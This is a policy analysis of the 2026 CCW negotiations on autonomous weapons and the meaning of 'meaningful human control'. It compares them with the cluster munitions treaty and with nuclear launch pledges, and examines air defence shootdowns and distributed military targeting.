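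The count of 98 is good evidence that most governments did not want to rule out a treaty. If all 98 were parties to the CCW, they would be about 77 percent of its members, easily enough in a body that decides by vote. But the CCW decides by consensus, so even 127 parties would not have been enough if the one remaining party objected.

Support is also lower among the states that speak most often. Automated Decision Research found that, of the 26 countries that spoke most at the March 2026 session, 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not and 5 had not declared a position. Only 49 countries spoke at that session, for themselves or for a group. The large totals therefore include many governments that have done little to work out what a treaty would say.

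### Four plans for the expert group

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November under a Swiss president, Julien Thöni. The expert group's mandate was about to expire. 日本時事新聞 compares three proposals for a new mandate with the decision the parties took.

| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
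| Austria and six other states | New protocol | Draft for the 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | New protocol | Draft for the 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year |
| Mandate adopted | Instrument "without prejudging its nature" | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

The United States argued in a working paper of 4 November that governments can apply a non-binding document at once, without waiting for ratification, and can revise it as technology and military practice change. It added that nobody had shown a need for new legal restrictions. A treaty can indeed take years to enter into force, but the American plan was the slowest of the four. Under it, the group would have reported to the next review conference in 2031, and a government that wanted quick results could have signed a voluntary declaration long before then.

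Austria and its six partners argued instead that states should settle the remaining disputes during negotiations, without repeating the same discussion beforehand. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, also called for urgent work on a binding instrument under the Convention.

The adopted mandate takes its deadline from the conference document and its meeting time from the American proposal. That leaves the expert group 20 days over two years to write an instrument, although it needed 30 days to agree on the elements. The seven states had asked for 25 days in the first year alone.

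### A dispute about procedure

Russia repeated that existing law suffices and objected to the conference's rules of procedure. Its objections forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). 日本時事新聞 reports that the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, dropped the preamble of their final declaration, and could not formally review how the Convention and its protocols were working, which is the main purpose of a review conference. The final document does not record who objected or why.

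The Convention had been in trouble for some time. After the informal meeting of 2024, the 2025 annual meeting was half an hour of administrative decisions, because the parties had struggled to find a country willing to chair it. Stop Killer Robots sees this as part of a deliberate effort to erode the Convention.

Whatever Russia's motive was, a procedural objection is convenient for a state that has endorsed human control but doesn't want a treaty. The state can use up a conference's time without explaining how much control it considers necessary. In November the parties were still arguing over a few words on the last night, and they finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November. Thöni said that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

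### An instrument of unknown legal status

The parties formally endorsed the September elements and told the expert group to turn them into an instrument. The group is to examine how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, which measures would help states implement it, and whether states need to codify and develop the law. In its 2028 report, the group must also recommend what legal status the instrument should have, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

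States have long been able to agree on human control because nobody has settled how much of it a rule would require. The new mandate also leaves the legal form open, which let Austria and the United States accept the same task. The parties also used the formula "without prejudging its nature" in 2023, but the group was only collecting elements then. Now it has to draft the document itself, and the legal form affects every sentence.

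A declaration might say that "states should ensure" that someone can deactivate a weapon or that it deactivates itself. A government whose munitions meet neither condition might accept that wording, because it could explain the exceptions later. In a protocol, its lawyers would want the exceptions written into the text before it signed. The September text lost a paragraph over the choice between "shall" and "should", and the same choice will come up throughout the instrument.

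Postponing the question of form could still improve the content. In the worked example of states A, B and C, C refused any precise rule stricter than its own reading of 2. It might accept "control of at least 5" in a declaration, and if its forces then got used to the stricter standard, it would have less to change under a treaty. The danger is that C agrees to the stricter number only on condition that it never becomes binding.

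The parties can leave the document's form open only until the text is complete, because a finished document either contains provisions for ratification and entry into force or does not. Governments can, however, go on reading "meaningful control" differently for decades. The parties have set a date for deciding the form but not for deciding how much control is enough, and the September text, which they have now endorsed, also leaves the latter question open.

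The talks may still miss the November 2026 deadline. The expert group needs consensus to recommend a legal form, and the parties need consensus to act on the recommendation, so a government that opposes a treaty can block one at either stage without objecting to human control. Austria could likewise refuse a voluntary text but, as in September, it would lose more than its opponents if the talks produced nothing.

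### Progress or delay

Thöni called the outcome a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament after more than ten years of talks, and evidence that diplomacy can still produce concrete results in a divided world. The Swiss foreign ministry defended it as a significant step forward and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. This view has some merit, since the group will write an instrument instead of listing elements, it has two years instead of three, and the parties agreed to add a full-time post to the small unit that supports the Convention.

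Thöni also told AFP that the next stage should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate. That sounds like the two-tier approach. The mandate, as 日本時事新聞 summarises it, is more cautious, since it leaves open whether the law needs developing at all. Thöni, the president of the conference, was already giving the more ambitious reading of a text that an American diplomat could read more narrowly with equal justification.

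Campaigners saw the result as a delay. Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, said that putting off a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk", and that armed forces were already using autonomous weapons technology on the battlefield. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called the result disappointing because "the technology is racing ahead". The ICRC was also critical, but took the overwhelming support for negotiations at the conference as a strong signal. In a working paper, it had complained that the expert group merely confirmed general principles of humanitarian law without agreeing on prohibitions or limits, and that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons was left out despite broad support.

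The two sides were comparing the mandate with different alternatives. Russia had asked in September for a group that would only continue discussions, and the mandate is clearly better than that for anyone who wants new rules. The seven states' plan called for a draft protocol by November 2027, whereas the mandate means a delay of at least a year and may not lead to a protocol at all. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse", which seems about right. The expert group's next session, from 1 to 5 March 2027, will provide some early evidence of whether the change from elements to an instrument was real. Delegations arriving with draft articles would suggest that it was, while reopening the definition of the weapons would suggest that the old talks are mostly continuing under a new name.

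### Negotiating outside the consensus rule

Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the Convention. Stop Killer Robots had written in 2025 that achieving a binding instrument mattered more than where it was negotiated. The General Assembly could convene negotiations by majority vote, or a group of willing states could hold its own, as happened for cluster munitions in the Oslo process.

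Defenders of the Convention reply that it includes the countries that matter most. The Dutch mission in Geneva, in Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, stresses that the Convention's parties include all major military powers, which is not true of some other weapons treaties. Japan told the UN in 2024 that, in a severe security environment, rules had to be made by consensus to be effective, and that every relevant state had to take part, including those with advanced technology. 日本時事新聞 explains the worry that a treaty without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would restrict Japan's weapons but not its neighbours'.

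The worry is reasonable, but staying in the Convention would not remove it, because a protocol binds only the states that join it. In May 2026, 111 of the Convention's 128 parties had joined the protocol on blinding lasers, which is often cited as a model. Consensus gives Russia and the United States a say in what a protocol contains, but they could weaken it and still decline to join.

As other treaties show, strong rules can keep states from joining or lead them to withdraw. Most of the General Assembly supports the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but as of October 2025 none of its 74 parties had nuclear weapons. The Assembly also voted 159 to 1 in 2025 to promote the landmine ban, while several countries reportedly intended to withdraw from it.

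A strong rule that only some states join can do more good than a weak rule that every state accepts, if those states have enough of the weapons. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the world's armed forces have 100 types of autonomous weapon. The weak rule would force changes to 5 of them. The strong rule would force changes to half of the types its members have, which is 10 if they have 20 but only 2 if they have 4. With these figures, the strong rule does more good whenever its members have more than 10 types between them, regardless of how many states join. The campaign's count of 98 states would be more useful to negotiators if it also showed how many types of autonomous weapon those states have.

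The calculation leaves out two possibilities. A strong treaty may also influence outsiders, by stigmatising certain weapons or making it awkward for allies to use them in joint operations. And a state under threat may refuse limits its enemy rejects, in which case the willing group would shrink once negotiations became serious. The willing states do have some weapons to give up. According to Stop Killer Robots, the early signatories of Brazil's statement included countries with a declared military interest in autonomous weapons, and France and Italy were on the list of 42.

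None of the counts shows how many governments would negotiate outside the Convention. In September 2026, 47 countries issued a joint statement asking for negotiations "within the CCW", and in October 163 voted for a text addressed to the CCW's parties. Supporters of a treaty made elsewhere would have to ask these governments again, and some that want the military powers present would probably say no.

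The possibility of leaving the Geneva talks could strengthen treaty supporters' position there. At present, a government that blocks a protocol can expect more talks. If it expected other states to write a stricter treaty without it and cared about the stigma or about operating with allies who had joined, it might accept a moderate protocol to prevent that. The threat has to be believable, so treaty supporters would need to find out before the 2028 report which states would leave with them.

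## Two comparisons: cluster munitions and nuclear launch decisions

States have negotiated outside the CCW before, when it could not deal with a weapon. In February 2007, a group of governments meeting in Oslo committed to a ban on cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians". That phrase was as open to interpretation as "meaningful human control", but fifteen months later they had a treaty with numerical criteria. Several nuclear powers have also promised human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but no binding rule has followed.

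### The pledge made in Oslo

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets. It endangers civilians because it hits everything across a wide area, and because some bomblets fail to explode and then act much like landmines. Up to four million bomblets fell on Lebanon during the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah, according to Riordan's *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, a legal note for the United Nations. That November the CCW's review conference still could not agree to negotiate restrictions, and Norway announced its own conference.

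Forty-nine states attended the Oslo Conference on Cluster Munitions. Mail & Guardian's *Forty-six nations call for cluster-bomb ban* (2007) reported that the United States, Russia, Israel and China stayed away, and that Poland, Romania and Japan attended but did not approve the final text. The other 46 attending states committed themselves in the conference's *Declaration* (2007) to conclude a legally binding instrument by 2008. The declaration did not define "unacceptable harm" or "cluster munitions".

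In *Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08*, a thesis based partly on his own attendance at the talks, Borrie (2012) calls the phrase a deliberate ambiguity. The Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of campaign groups, had adopted it a few weeks earlier to mask a disagreement among its members. Some wanted to demand a ban on all cluster munitions, while others wanted to ban only inaccurate and unreliable types, which they thought more states would support. The minutes show that nobody at the meeting much liked the compromise, but it let each group campaign for what it preferred.

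The phrase worked the same way for governments. Disarmament Diplomacy, a specialist journal, noted that France, Germany and Britain, all users or producers of the weapons, joined the pledge. They could hope that their more advanced models would be judged acceptable. A few delegations complained that the wording implied some harm was acceptable. They were right to object, because the whole negotiation would depend on whether the phrase described some cluster munitions or all of them.

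### From harm to numbers

Negotiators first had to choose how to decide which cluster munitions to ban. They could sort existing types into good and bad, as technical discussions in the CCW had tried to do for years, which required campaigners to prove that each type was harmful. Or they could define the weapon broadly, ban whatever met the definition, and require any government that wanted an exception to show that the type was not harmful. Richard Moyes, who later co-wrote the paper on the four elements of meaningful human control, was among the campaigners who pressed for the second method, and the negotiators adopted it.

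The next step was to reject a proposal from states defending the weapon, which would have allowed any model of which less than one percent of the bomblets failed to explode. Opponents replied, as Riordan recounts, that manufacturers measured failure rates in perfect conditions, whereas in combat bomblets catch in trees, land on soft soil or fall on those that have already exploded. Even if every bomblet that fell on Lebanon had met the standard, one percent of four million would still have left up to 40,000 unexploded. A low failure rate also does not protect people in the target area from the bomblets that do explode.

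The negotiators finally turned to features that an engineer can check by examining the weapon. The convention that 107 states adopted in Dublin on 30 May 2008 covers any conventional munition that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each, as its text in the United Nations library shows. It leaves out flares, smoke and a few other devices, and exempts a munition that has all five of these features:

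1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
3. Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
4. Each has an electronic mechanism that destroys it if it has not exploded.
5. Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it, for example a battery that runs down and leaves it unable to explode.

The first three deal with effects over a wide area, since a handful of heavy submunitions that target individual vehicles cannot cover a whole field. The last two deal with what remains on the ground. The definition no longer includes the word "unacceptable", so nobody applying it has to decide how much harm is too much.

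Germany's remaining stock shows how little judgement the test needs. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the campaign's annual survey, records that Germany keeps 50 cluster munitions for permitted research and training, containing 3,150 submunitions, or an average of 63 each. A shell with 63 submunitions fails the first requirement, so the other four need not be checked. It would be illegal to use even if its owner proved that only one bomblet in ten thousand fails, or promised to fire it only at an empty airfield.

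A shell with two six-kilogram submunitions meets all five requirements if each submunition has a sensor that searches for an armoured vehicle, a self-destruct mechanism and a battery that soon runs down. The shell is then not a cluster munition in law, but it would be one without the self-destruct mechanism.

The cluster munitions convention bans munitions that release small explosive submunitions in all but one of the 32 possible combinations of five characteristics. China's proposal for autonomous weapons also uses five characteristics, but it would ban only one of the 32 combinations.

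Riordan describes the exemption as unambiguously directed at advanced weapons that sense and destroy armoured vehicles, which is what sensor-fused munitions like the SMArt 155 do. This is awkward for the present debate. The convention treats a sensor that picks out a target as a safeguard, because the alternative was scattering bomblets over a wide area, while Article 36 treats the same sensor as a reason to ask what the commander knew. The negotiators' definition measures two particular harms well, but it does not measure the loss of human control, so it does not address a case in which such a shell targets a school bus at a crossroads.

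### The same weapon under a veto

The CCW kept working after the Oslo process began. The two make an unusually good comparison because they dealt with the same weapon at the same time, and many of the same governments took part in both. In November 2007 the CCW's parties agreed to "negotiate a proposal" on cluster munitions that would balance military and humanitarian considerations, and they set aside seven weeks for meetings in 2008. Borrie thinks this mandate was weaker than the Oslo Declaration in almost every way. The Oslo process produced a treaty in May 2008, but the CCW's parties could not agree on a text.

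The CCW had enough time to reach an agreement, but it included the states with the most to lose, and any of them could block one. In the Oslo process, those states would have had to attend and persuade the others.

The strongest states could still weaken the treaty from outside, though they couldn't prevent it. About 15 governments, mostly military allies of the United States, formed a loose "like-minded" group that worried about losing sensor-fused weapons and about fighting alongside allies who kept their cluster munitions. The exemption protects sensor-fused weapons, and another article allows joint operations with states outside the treaty. According to Borrie, American diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks support the view that Washington manufactured the worry about joint operations to slow its allies down.

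In 2011 the veto helped supporters of the stricter rule on cluster munitions. The CCW had continued drafting a less ambitious agreement, and more than 50 states, most of them already members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, refused to join a consensus on it because they thought it would undermine the stricter rule. They could refuse because they already had a treaty. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons had no such treaty in September 2026, and they accepted the deletions.

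### The convention in 2026

Mines Action Canada (2026) published the coalition's figures shortly before the convention's Third Review Conference, which opened in Laos on 14 September. The convention has 112 parties, and another 12 states have signed but not ratified it. No state is confirmed to have used, produced or transferred cluster munitions after joining. Forty-two parties have destroyed all their declared stocks, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions.

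Riordan points out that most of the early members had no cluster munitions, so the clean record partly reflects who chose to join. The destroyed stocks are better evidence that the rule changed states' behavior, because the states that destroyed them gave up weapons they had paid for.

The coalition lists 18 countries that still make cluster munitions or reserve the right to, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine. None is a party to the treaty. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, at least 927 of them in Ukraine, where both armies use the weapons. States outside the treaty are under no general prohibition on cluster munitions as such, as the Lieber Institute's *Cluster Munitions and the Ukraine War* explains for Russia. Only the ordinary rules on indiscriminate attacks apply.

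The treaty has also lost Lithuania, whose withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. The ICRC said that no state had previously withdrawn from a global humanitarian treaty. The Lithuanian president's office argued that the restrictions limited the country's defence and weakened deterrence, according to Via Baltica's *Lithuania*, a news digest. At least 47 countries condemned the decision, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in. Because the rule was precise, Lithuania could not reinterpret its promise, so a government that wanted the weapons had to withdraw publicly. Under a vague rule, it might instead have judged the harm from its own cluster munitions acceptable.

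American policy has moved in the same direction. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the convention, and only Russia joined it. Handicap International also reports that in August 2026 the State Department notified Congress of a planned transfer of almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine, with a Bulgarian company among those involved. Bulgaria is a party to the convention, which forbids its members to help anyone transfer the weapons. If the transfer goes ahead, other members can cite that specific rule when they question Bulgaria.

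### Human control over nuclear launch

In a 2022 paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to maintaining "human control and involvement" in all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about the use of nuclear weapons. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly's resolution on nuclear command systems, quotes this wording as a long-standing policy of France and Britain. It also quotes the agreement between US President Biden and Chinese President Xi on 16 November 2024 to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear ...".

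The two formulas differ more than they seem to. The 2024 formula covers only the decision. The earlier one also covers actions that inform the decision or carry it out, but only if they are "critical", and each government decides which actions qualify.

Much happens before and after a launch decision. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes nuclear command, control and communications as a set of connected systems for situational awareness, planning, decision-making, managing forces and executing commands. AI could be used in any of them. Software might classify a radar track as a missile, estimate where it will land, rank the possible responses and recommend one. A president who then approved the recommendation would still have made the decision, so the 2024 promise would be kept.

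A rough calculation shows how much the warning system may have influenced the decision by then. Suppose the system checks its sensors once a minute, detects 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm in one check in a million. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the system will produce about one false alarm every two years. If the chance of a real attack in any year is one in a thousand, about one alarm in 530 is genuine. A president who knows this will wait for other evidence, but one who has ten minutes and has been told that the system is 99 percent accurate may not. RSIS says that there is little data on which to train or test real systems, and that people under pressure tend to rely on recommendations that look objective.

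Neither formula specifies whether a person must check the sensor data independently, how long the president must have to decide, or whether software may narrow the options. Both do exclude a machine that launches by itself, and it matters somewhat that two rivals said so together. In the earlier example of states A, B and C, this rules out the attacks that score close to 0.

### The 2025 vote

In its December 2025 resolution, the General Assembly tried to extend the promise from the launch decision to nuclear command systems as a whole. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to explain how they put this into practice.

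None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution, although it takes note of the statements by four of their governments. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

Their reasons varied. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves before the Assembly took it up. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out the potential benefits of AI in these systems, and RSIS reports that China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan said that the resolution left out some risks and did not account for differences in how states manage their forces. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the American vote as part of the Trump administration's wider resistance to international controls on AI.

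The argument about benefits is the most informative of these. It makes little sense unless the three governments expect to use AI somewhere in nuclear command, and it is compatible with everything they had promised about the final decision. The vote therefore suggests that their agreement covers roughly the final decision and not the systems around it, but it doesn't show that they were insincere.

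The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. In April, *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from India's Observer Research Foundation, still found the effort limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. RSIS thinks the main task ahead is to define human control and oversight for such systems, which the Geneva talks have been trying to do for autonomous weapons for over a decade.

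### Four conditions

| Condition | Cluster munitions, Oslo process | Nuclear launch | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deadline | End of 2008, for a binding treaty | None | 2028, for an instrument of unknown legal status |
| A veto | None for states that stayed away | Each government controls its own promise | Any CCW party |
| A measurable proxy for the vague term | Number and weight of submunitions, target detection, self-destruction, self-deactivation | None | Limits on targets, area and time, so far without figures |
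| Cost of compliance to the strongest states | High, so they stayed out | Very low for the final decision, higher for the systems around it | High, and probably rising |

Two cases cannot show how much each condition matters, but the parallel CCW talks on cluster munitions provide some further evidence. Those talks also had a timetable, and their members could have borrowed any measurement that the Oslo process produced. These were not enough while states that wanted to keep the weapons could block the text.

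The veto matters less when states give up little by making a promise. The United States and China each had to agree to every word of their 2024 statement. They could do so because neither president was likely to want a machine to make the decision to use nuclear weapons for him. Consensus can evidently produce a common standard at the level the most reluctant participant has already accepted. If the Geneva talks produce a binding protocol in 2028 with the support of Russia and the United States, we should expect this kind of rule, unless either government changes its view of the value of autonomous weapons.

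The deadline for a cluster munitions ban probably helped most by limiting how long the ambiguity could last. The states in Oslo put off the definition, but they had promised a legally binding ban by a certain date and could not ban the weapon without defining it. The CCW's 2028 deadline is weaker because states can meet it with an instrument that repeats "control and human judgment" without specifying how much of either it requires.

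### Where the comparisons fail

The greatest difficulty with the cluster munitions comparison, as with landmines, is that human control concerns how a weapon is used and cannot be established by inspecting the weapon. An engineer can take a shell apart and count its submunitions. The engineer could also take apart the loitering munition that has no radio link and find that its software is fixed, that it searches for armoured vehicles and that it destroys itself after six hours. These findings would be the same whether the munition was used over an empty sea or a motorway, but only over the sea would its commander know what it will hit.

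Negotiators could copy the Dublin method anyway and accept that the rule will sometimes be unfair. The convention bans the shell with 63 bomblets even for an attack on an airfield with no civilians for miles. A treaty on autonomous weapons could prohibit any that can search for longer than 30 minutes. Inspectors could check the limit, though a software update could later change it. But the treaty would ban a harmless six-hour patrol at sea and permit a 20-minute search over a town. The number of bomblets is closely tied to the harm they do almost anywhere, whereas search time is a poor measure of control unless one also knows where the weapon is searching.

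A better proxy might be a record of each attack, showing the area the commander set, the age of the last image and who approved the target profile. This would measure use, but the state under suspicion would hold the record. The traceability requirement, which might have obliged states to keep such records, was deleted in September.

The balance of evidence was also different in 2007. Borrie cites a survey by Handicap International's Belgian branch that confirmed at least 13,306 casualties of cluster munitions, about 98 percent of them civilians. Norwegian officials asked their American counterparts to prove that the weapons were militarily useful and were not convinced by the answers. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have no comparable count of victims, and armed forces are much surer that they want these weapons. States that followed the Oslo example today would be giving up more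 on weaker evidence of harm.

Nuclear launch decisions are a closer comparison than cluster munitions in one respect, because control over a launch is also a matter of procedure, which an inspector cannot see in a missile. The comparison fails on the number of decisions involved. Everyone knows which human decision is supposed to count in a nuclear launch, and a handful of people in nine countries can make it. With autonomous weapons, states disagree about whether the decision that counts belongs to the engineer, the commander or the operator. A nuclear power that promises to have a person take every launch decision may never have to take one, but an army that made the same promise for its drones might have to keep it hundreds of times a day, often with the radio link jammed.

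## How military practice gives the term a meaning

Armed forces have to decide how much human control is enough whenever they put an automatic weapon into service, so they can't wait for diplomats to define it. Since 1987, US law has allowed ballistic missile defences to use lethal force only after an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Bode and Watts (2021) point out in *Meaning-less Human Control* that nobody ever defined such a decision. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked for many years on the American Patriot air defence system, wrote that the army could meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

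Bode and Watts think something similar is happening to meaningful human control. They argue that while diplomats discuss future weapons, armed forces have used existing ones in ways that lower the accepted standard of control. If they are right, the term has acquired a meaning that no government agreed to in Geneva.

### Twenty-eight systems and five shootdowns

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems, from ships' guns to ballistic missile defences, that at least 60 states have operated. They relied on manufacturers' marketing, defence ministries' press releases, think tank reports, news stories and existing databases. Where they could, they recorded how quickly each system can fire in automatic mode after detecting a target and how many targets it can handle at once. Several short-range systems reportedly need about six seconds. The Russian S-400 needs nine or ten and can engage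 up to 36 targets.

These sources have weaknesses. Manufacturers may exaggerate what their products can do, and neither they nor defence ministries are likely to publicise failed tests. The rules of engagement, which tell crews when they may fire, are mostly secret and change with the situation. The catalogue is therefore a better guide to what a system can do without its operators than to what crews let it do. Bode and Watts call its entries "more indicative" than definite.

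To find out what operators do, they examined five shootdowns that had left a fuller public record.

| Aircraft | System | Deaths | What hampered the crew's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Aegis, on an American cruiser | 290 | A changed track number, a misread altitude and four minutes to decide |
| British Tornado and American F-18, 2003 (two shootdowns) | Patriot | 3 | Wrong classification by the system, and little training in when to doubt it |
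| Malaysia Airlines 17, 2014 | Buk, in eastern Ukraine | 298 | A launcher apparently working alone, without a link to civilian air traffic data |
| Ukraine International Airlines 752, 2020 | Tor-M1, in Iran | 176 | About ten seconds to interpret the radar, and no contact with superiors |

The American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air 655 took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. Aegis, the ship's combat system, automatically changed the airliner's track number, and the old number went to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain did not know this. His crew told him that the approaching aircraft was descending, although Aegis showed it climbing, and he fired. The USS Sides, a nearby frigate without Aegis, had the same radar data, but its captain held his fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a combat aircraft.

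The captain of the Vincennes personally decided to fire and could have refused. He was in control by the simplest test, which is whether a person took positive action. The Pentagon concluded that Aegis had performed as designed. Bode and Watts object that the focus on human error distracts from how a complicated system shapes what its operators can know.

The loss of the Tornado supports them more strongly, because the machine made the first mistake. Patriot classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, using criteria that covered many such missiles around the world rather than only those Iraq was known to have. The jet did not answer the signal used to identify friendly aircraft, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and the officer who made the call was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh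 out of training. The army had become so confident in the automatic mode that it had reduced its crews' training and experience. It had also seen the identification equipment perform badly in exercises. Two of Patriot's eleven engagements in that campaign were against friendly aircraft.

### From shorter decisions to a lower standard

Bode and Watts describe a process that starts when faster missiles leave less time to react, so engineers automate the detection and classification of targets. Operators then monitor the weapon instead of working it. Their workload swings from too little in quiet periods to too much when many things happen at once, and they lose the practice that would help them spot a mistake. Since the machine is usually right, they also come to accept its output without question, a tendency known as automation bias. A human must still give approval, but no longer has independent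 grounds for refusing it. Engineers then take this arrangement as the starting point for the next upgrade.

The argument so far concerns how well people perform. A lower standard will emerge only if governments and others also come to accept the arrangement, and there is some evidence that they have. In 2018 the United States told the expert group that less human involvement might be more appropriate in certain defensive weapons, and named Phalanx (a close-in gun), Aegis and Patriot. Two of these systems had been involved in the shootdowns. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Iron Dome, an Israeli rocket defence, "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control" because they work within tight limits, target munitions and let a person override them. Horowitz and Scharre had already required their definition to allow weapons that armed forces had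 long accepted.

Bode (2023) extends the argument beyond air defence in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, saying that autonomous technologies already in weapons have shaped how states think about human control. She and Watts later examined the same issue for loitering munitions in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*. Bode and colleagues expect that, while there are no global rules, states' use of such weapons will keep shaping the norms of warfare. They focus on China, Russia and the United States.

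The Tornado case is enough to show that a person can formally approve an action without being able to assess it. Bode and Watts's study cannot show how often this happens, because they chose failures and had no figures for crews who had equally little time and made the right decision. It also cannot show that less automation would have saved the aircraft. The comparison between the Vincennes and the Sides suggests that it might have, but the ships had different captains and the Vincennes was in the middle of a gunfight.

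People under pressure misidentify aircraft with or without automation, and automation may sometimes prevent the mistake. Bode and Watts suspect that the Tor-M1 crew in Iran was working in manual mode, because the system's software would not have classified an airliner as a cruise missile. If so, a person made a mistake that the machine would probably have avoided. They also name the Soviet shootdown of a Korean airliner in 1983 as a similar case, but there a fighter pilot fired the missiles.

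The accepted standard of human control can also rise. After the shootdowns of 2003, Patriot crews had to get specific authorisation from an air force controller before firing. According to Hawley, this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles leave too little time to ask. After the Iran Air disaster, the US Navy spent seven years on research and redesigned the Aegis displays. Armed forces evidently sometimes require more control than they have to, at least after a public disaster.

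The claim of a worldwide norm is therefore the weakest part of the study. Bode and Watts describe the norm as implicit, which makes it hard to refute. A government that says nothing about the six seconds its operators have may think that is enough time, or may prefer not to discuss the matter.

### A pilot who never sees the target

Bode and Watts concentrate on the person at the console. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argues in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) that any analysis of human control should centre instead on how armed forces choose and attack targets. For her research, she interviewed or spoke with more than 50 practitioners and observed exercises and war games. In a 2019 article in *Global Policy*, she concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

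She explained why in an earlier version of the argument on the ICRC's blog, using the example of an F-16 pilot ordered to bomb a military compound at night, in heavy rain and under thick cloud. Before take-off the pilot receives a package describing the target and giving its coordinates, the expected harm to civilians, the recommended bombs and the point to hit. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already checked and approved the target. Once the pilot is within range, the computer displays a suggested release time and the pilot presses the switch. Satellite signals guide the bombs to the coordinates. The pilot never sees the compound, gathers no intelligence about it and makes no legal assessment.

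The pilot of a crewed aircraft on an ordinary mission comes close to Article 36's example of a person who presses a "fire" button only because a computer suggests it. One could answer that the pilot knows what the target is and has good reason to trust the people who approved it. Ekelhof considers the question misdirected and would instead ask how the military organisation ensures control over its critical decisions, which many people make at different times. She calls this distributed control, and warns that rules based on a misunderstanding of targeting could weaken existing law.

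Ekelhof is right that requiring the last person in the chain to understand everything would rule out many carefully planned bombings. But her example works because somebody examined the particular compound before the pilot took off. Nobody had examined the particular target in the Tornado case, and nobody does when a loitering munition searches an area for anything resembling an armoured vehicle. Its planners have approved only a type of target and a place. Distributed control can justify a pilot's ignorance only if somebody else has the knowledge the pilot lacks.

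### Many hands

Trabucco (2023), in *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?*, traces human control further back than Ekelhof does, to include the people who design the weapon. She uses a scenario in which a drone fires while its operator is still deliberating to argue that public debate overlooks developers and planners. A navy's decision to send an autonomous weapon to the open sea instead of a city probably protects civilians more than anything an operator could do in three seconds.

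Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* makes a similar case in more detail. Engineers choose the training data, and biased data may lead a weapon to misidentify targets systematically. Commanders set the area, the duration and the permitted categories of target. Operators guide the weapon, observe it and stop it if necessary, but in some ways they have the least control. The article concludes that states must specify who exercises judgement, when and where. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), published by the US Army War College, likewise divides the human role into certification, authority, restriction and accountability.

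Some people outside the armed forces also take this broad view. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law notes that the earliest version of the concept, by Richard Moyes of Article 36, did not require physical control over a weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports from the Geneva session of March 2026 that several governments also want human control throughout a weapon's life.

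If everyone has some control, nobody may have enough to prevent a bad attack. Trabucco mentions the "many hands problem", which is usually about whom to blame when many people have helped to build and use a machine. She treats the many hands as an opportunity, since each stage offers another chance to apply human judgement. But she also says that meaningful human control does not exist at any single stage, and that the stages do not necessarily add up to it. A commander therefore has no way to tell whether there is enough control.

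The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown listed several contributing factors: Patriot's classification criteria, the firing doctrine and crew training, the battery's autonomous operation, the identification procedures, the jet's own identification equipment, and the crew's orders. People had controlled every one of these, in some cases years in advance. Of those people, perhaps only the lieutenant, who had a minute to decide and had learned to trust the screen, was in a position to see that this track was a British jet.

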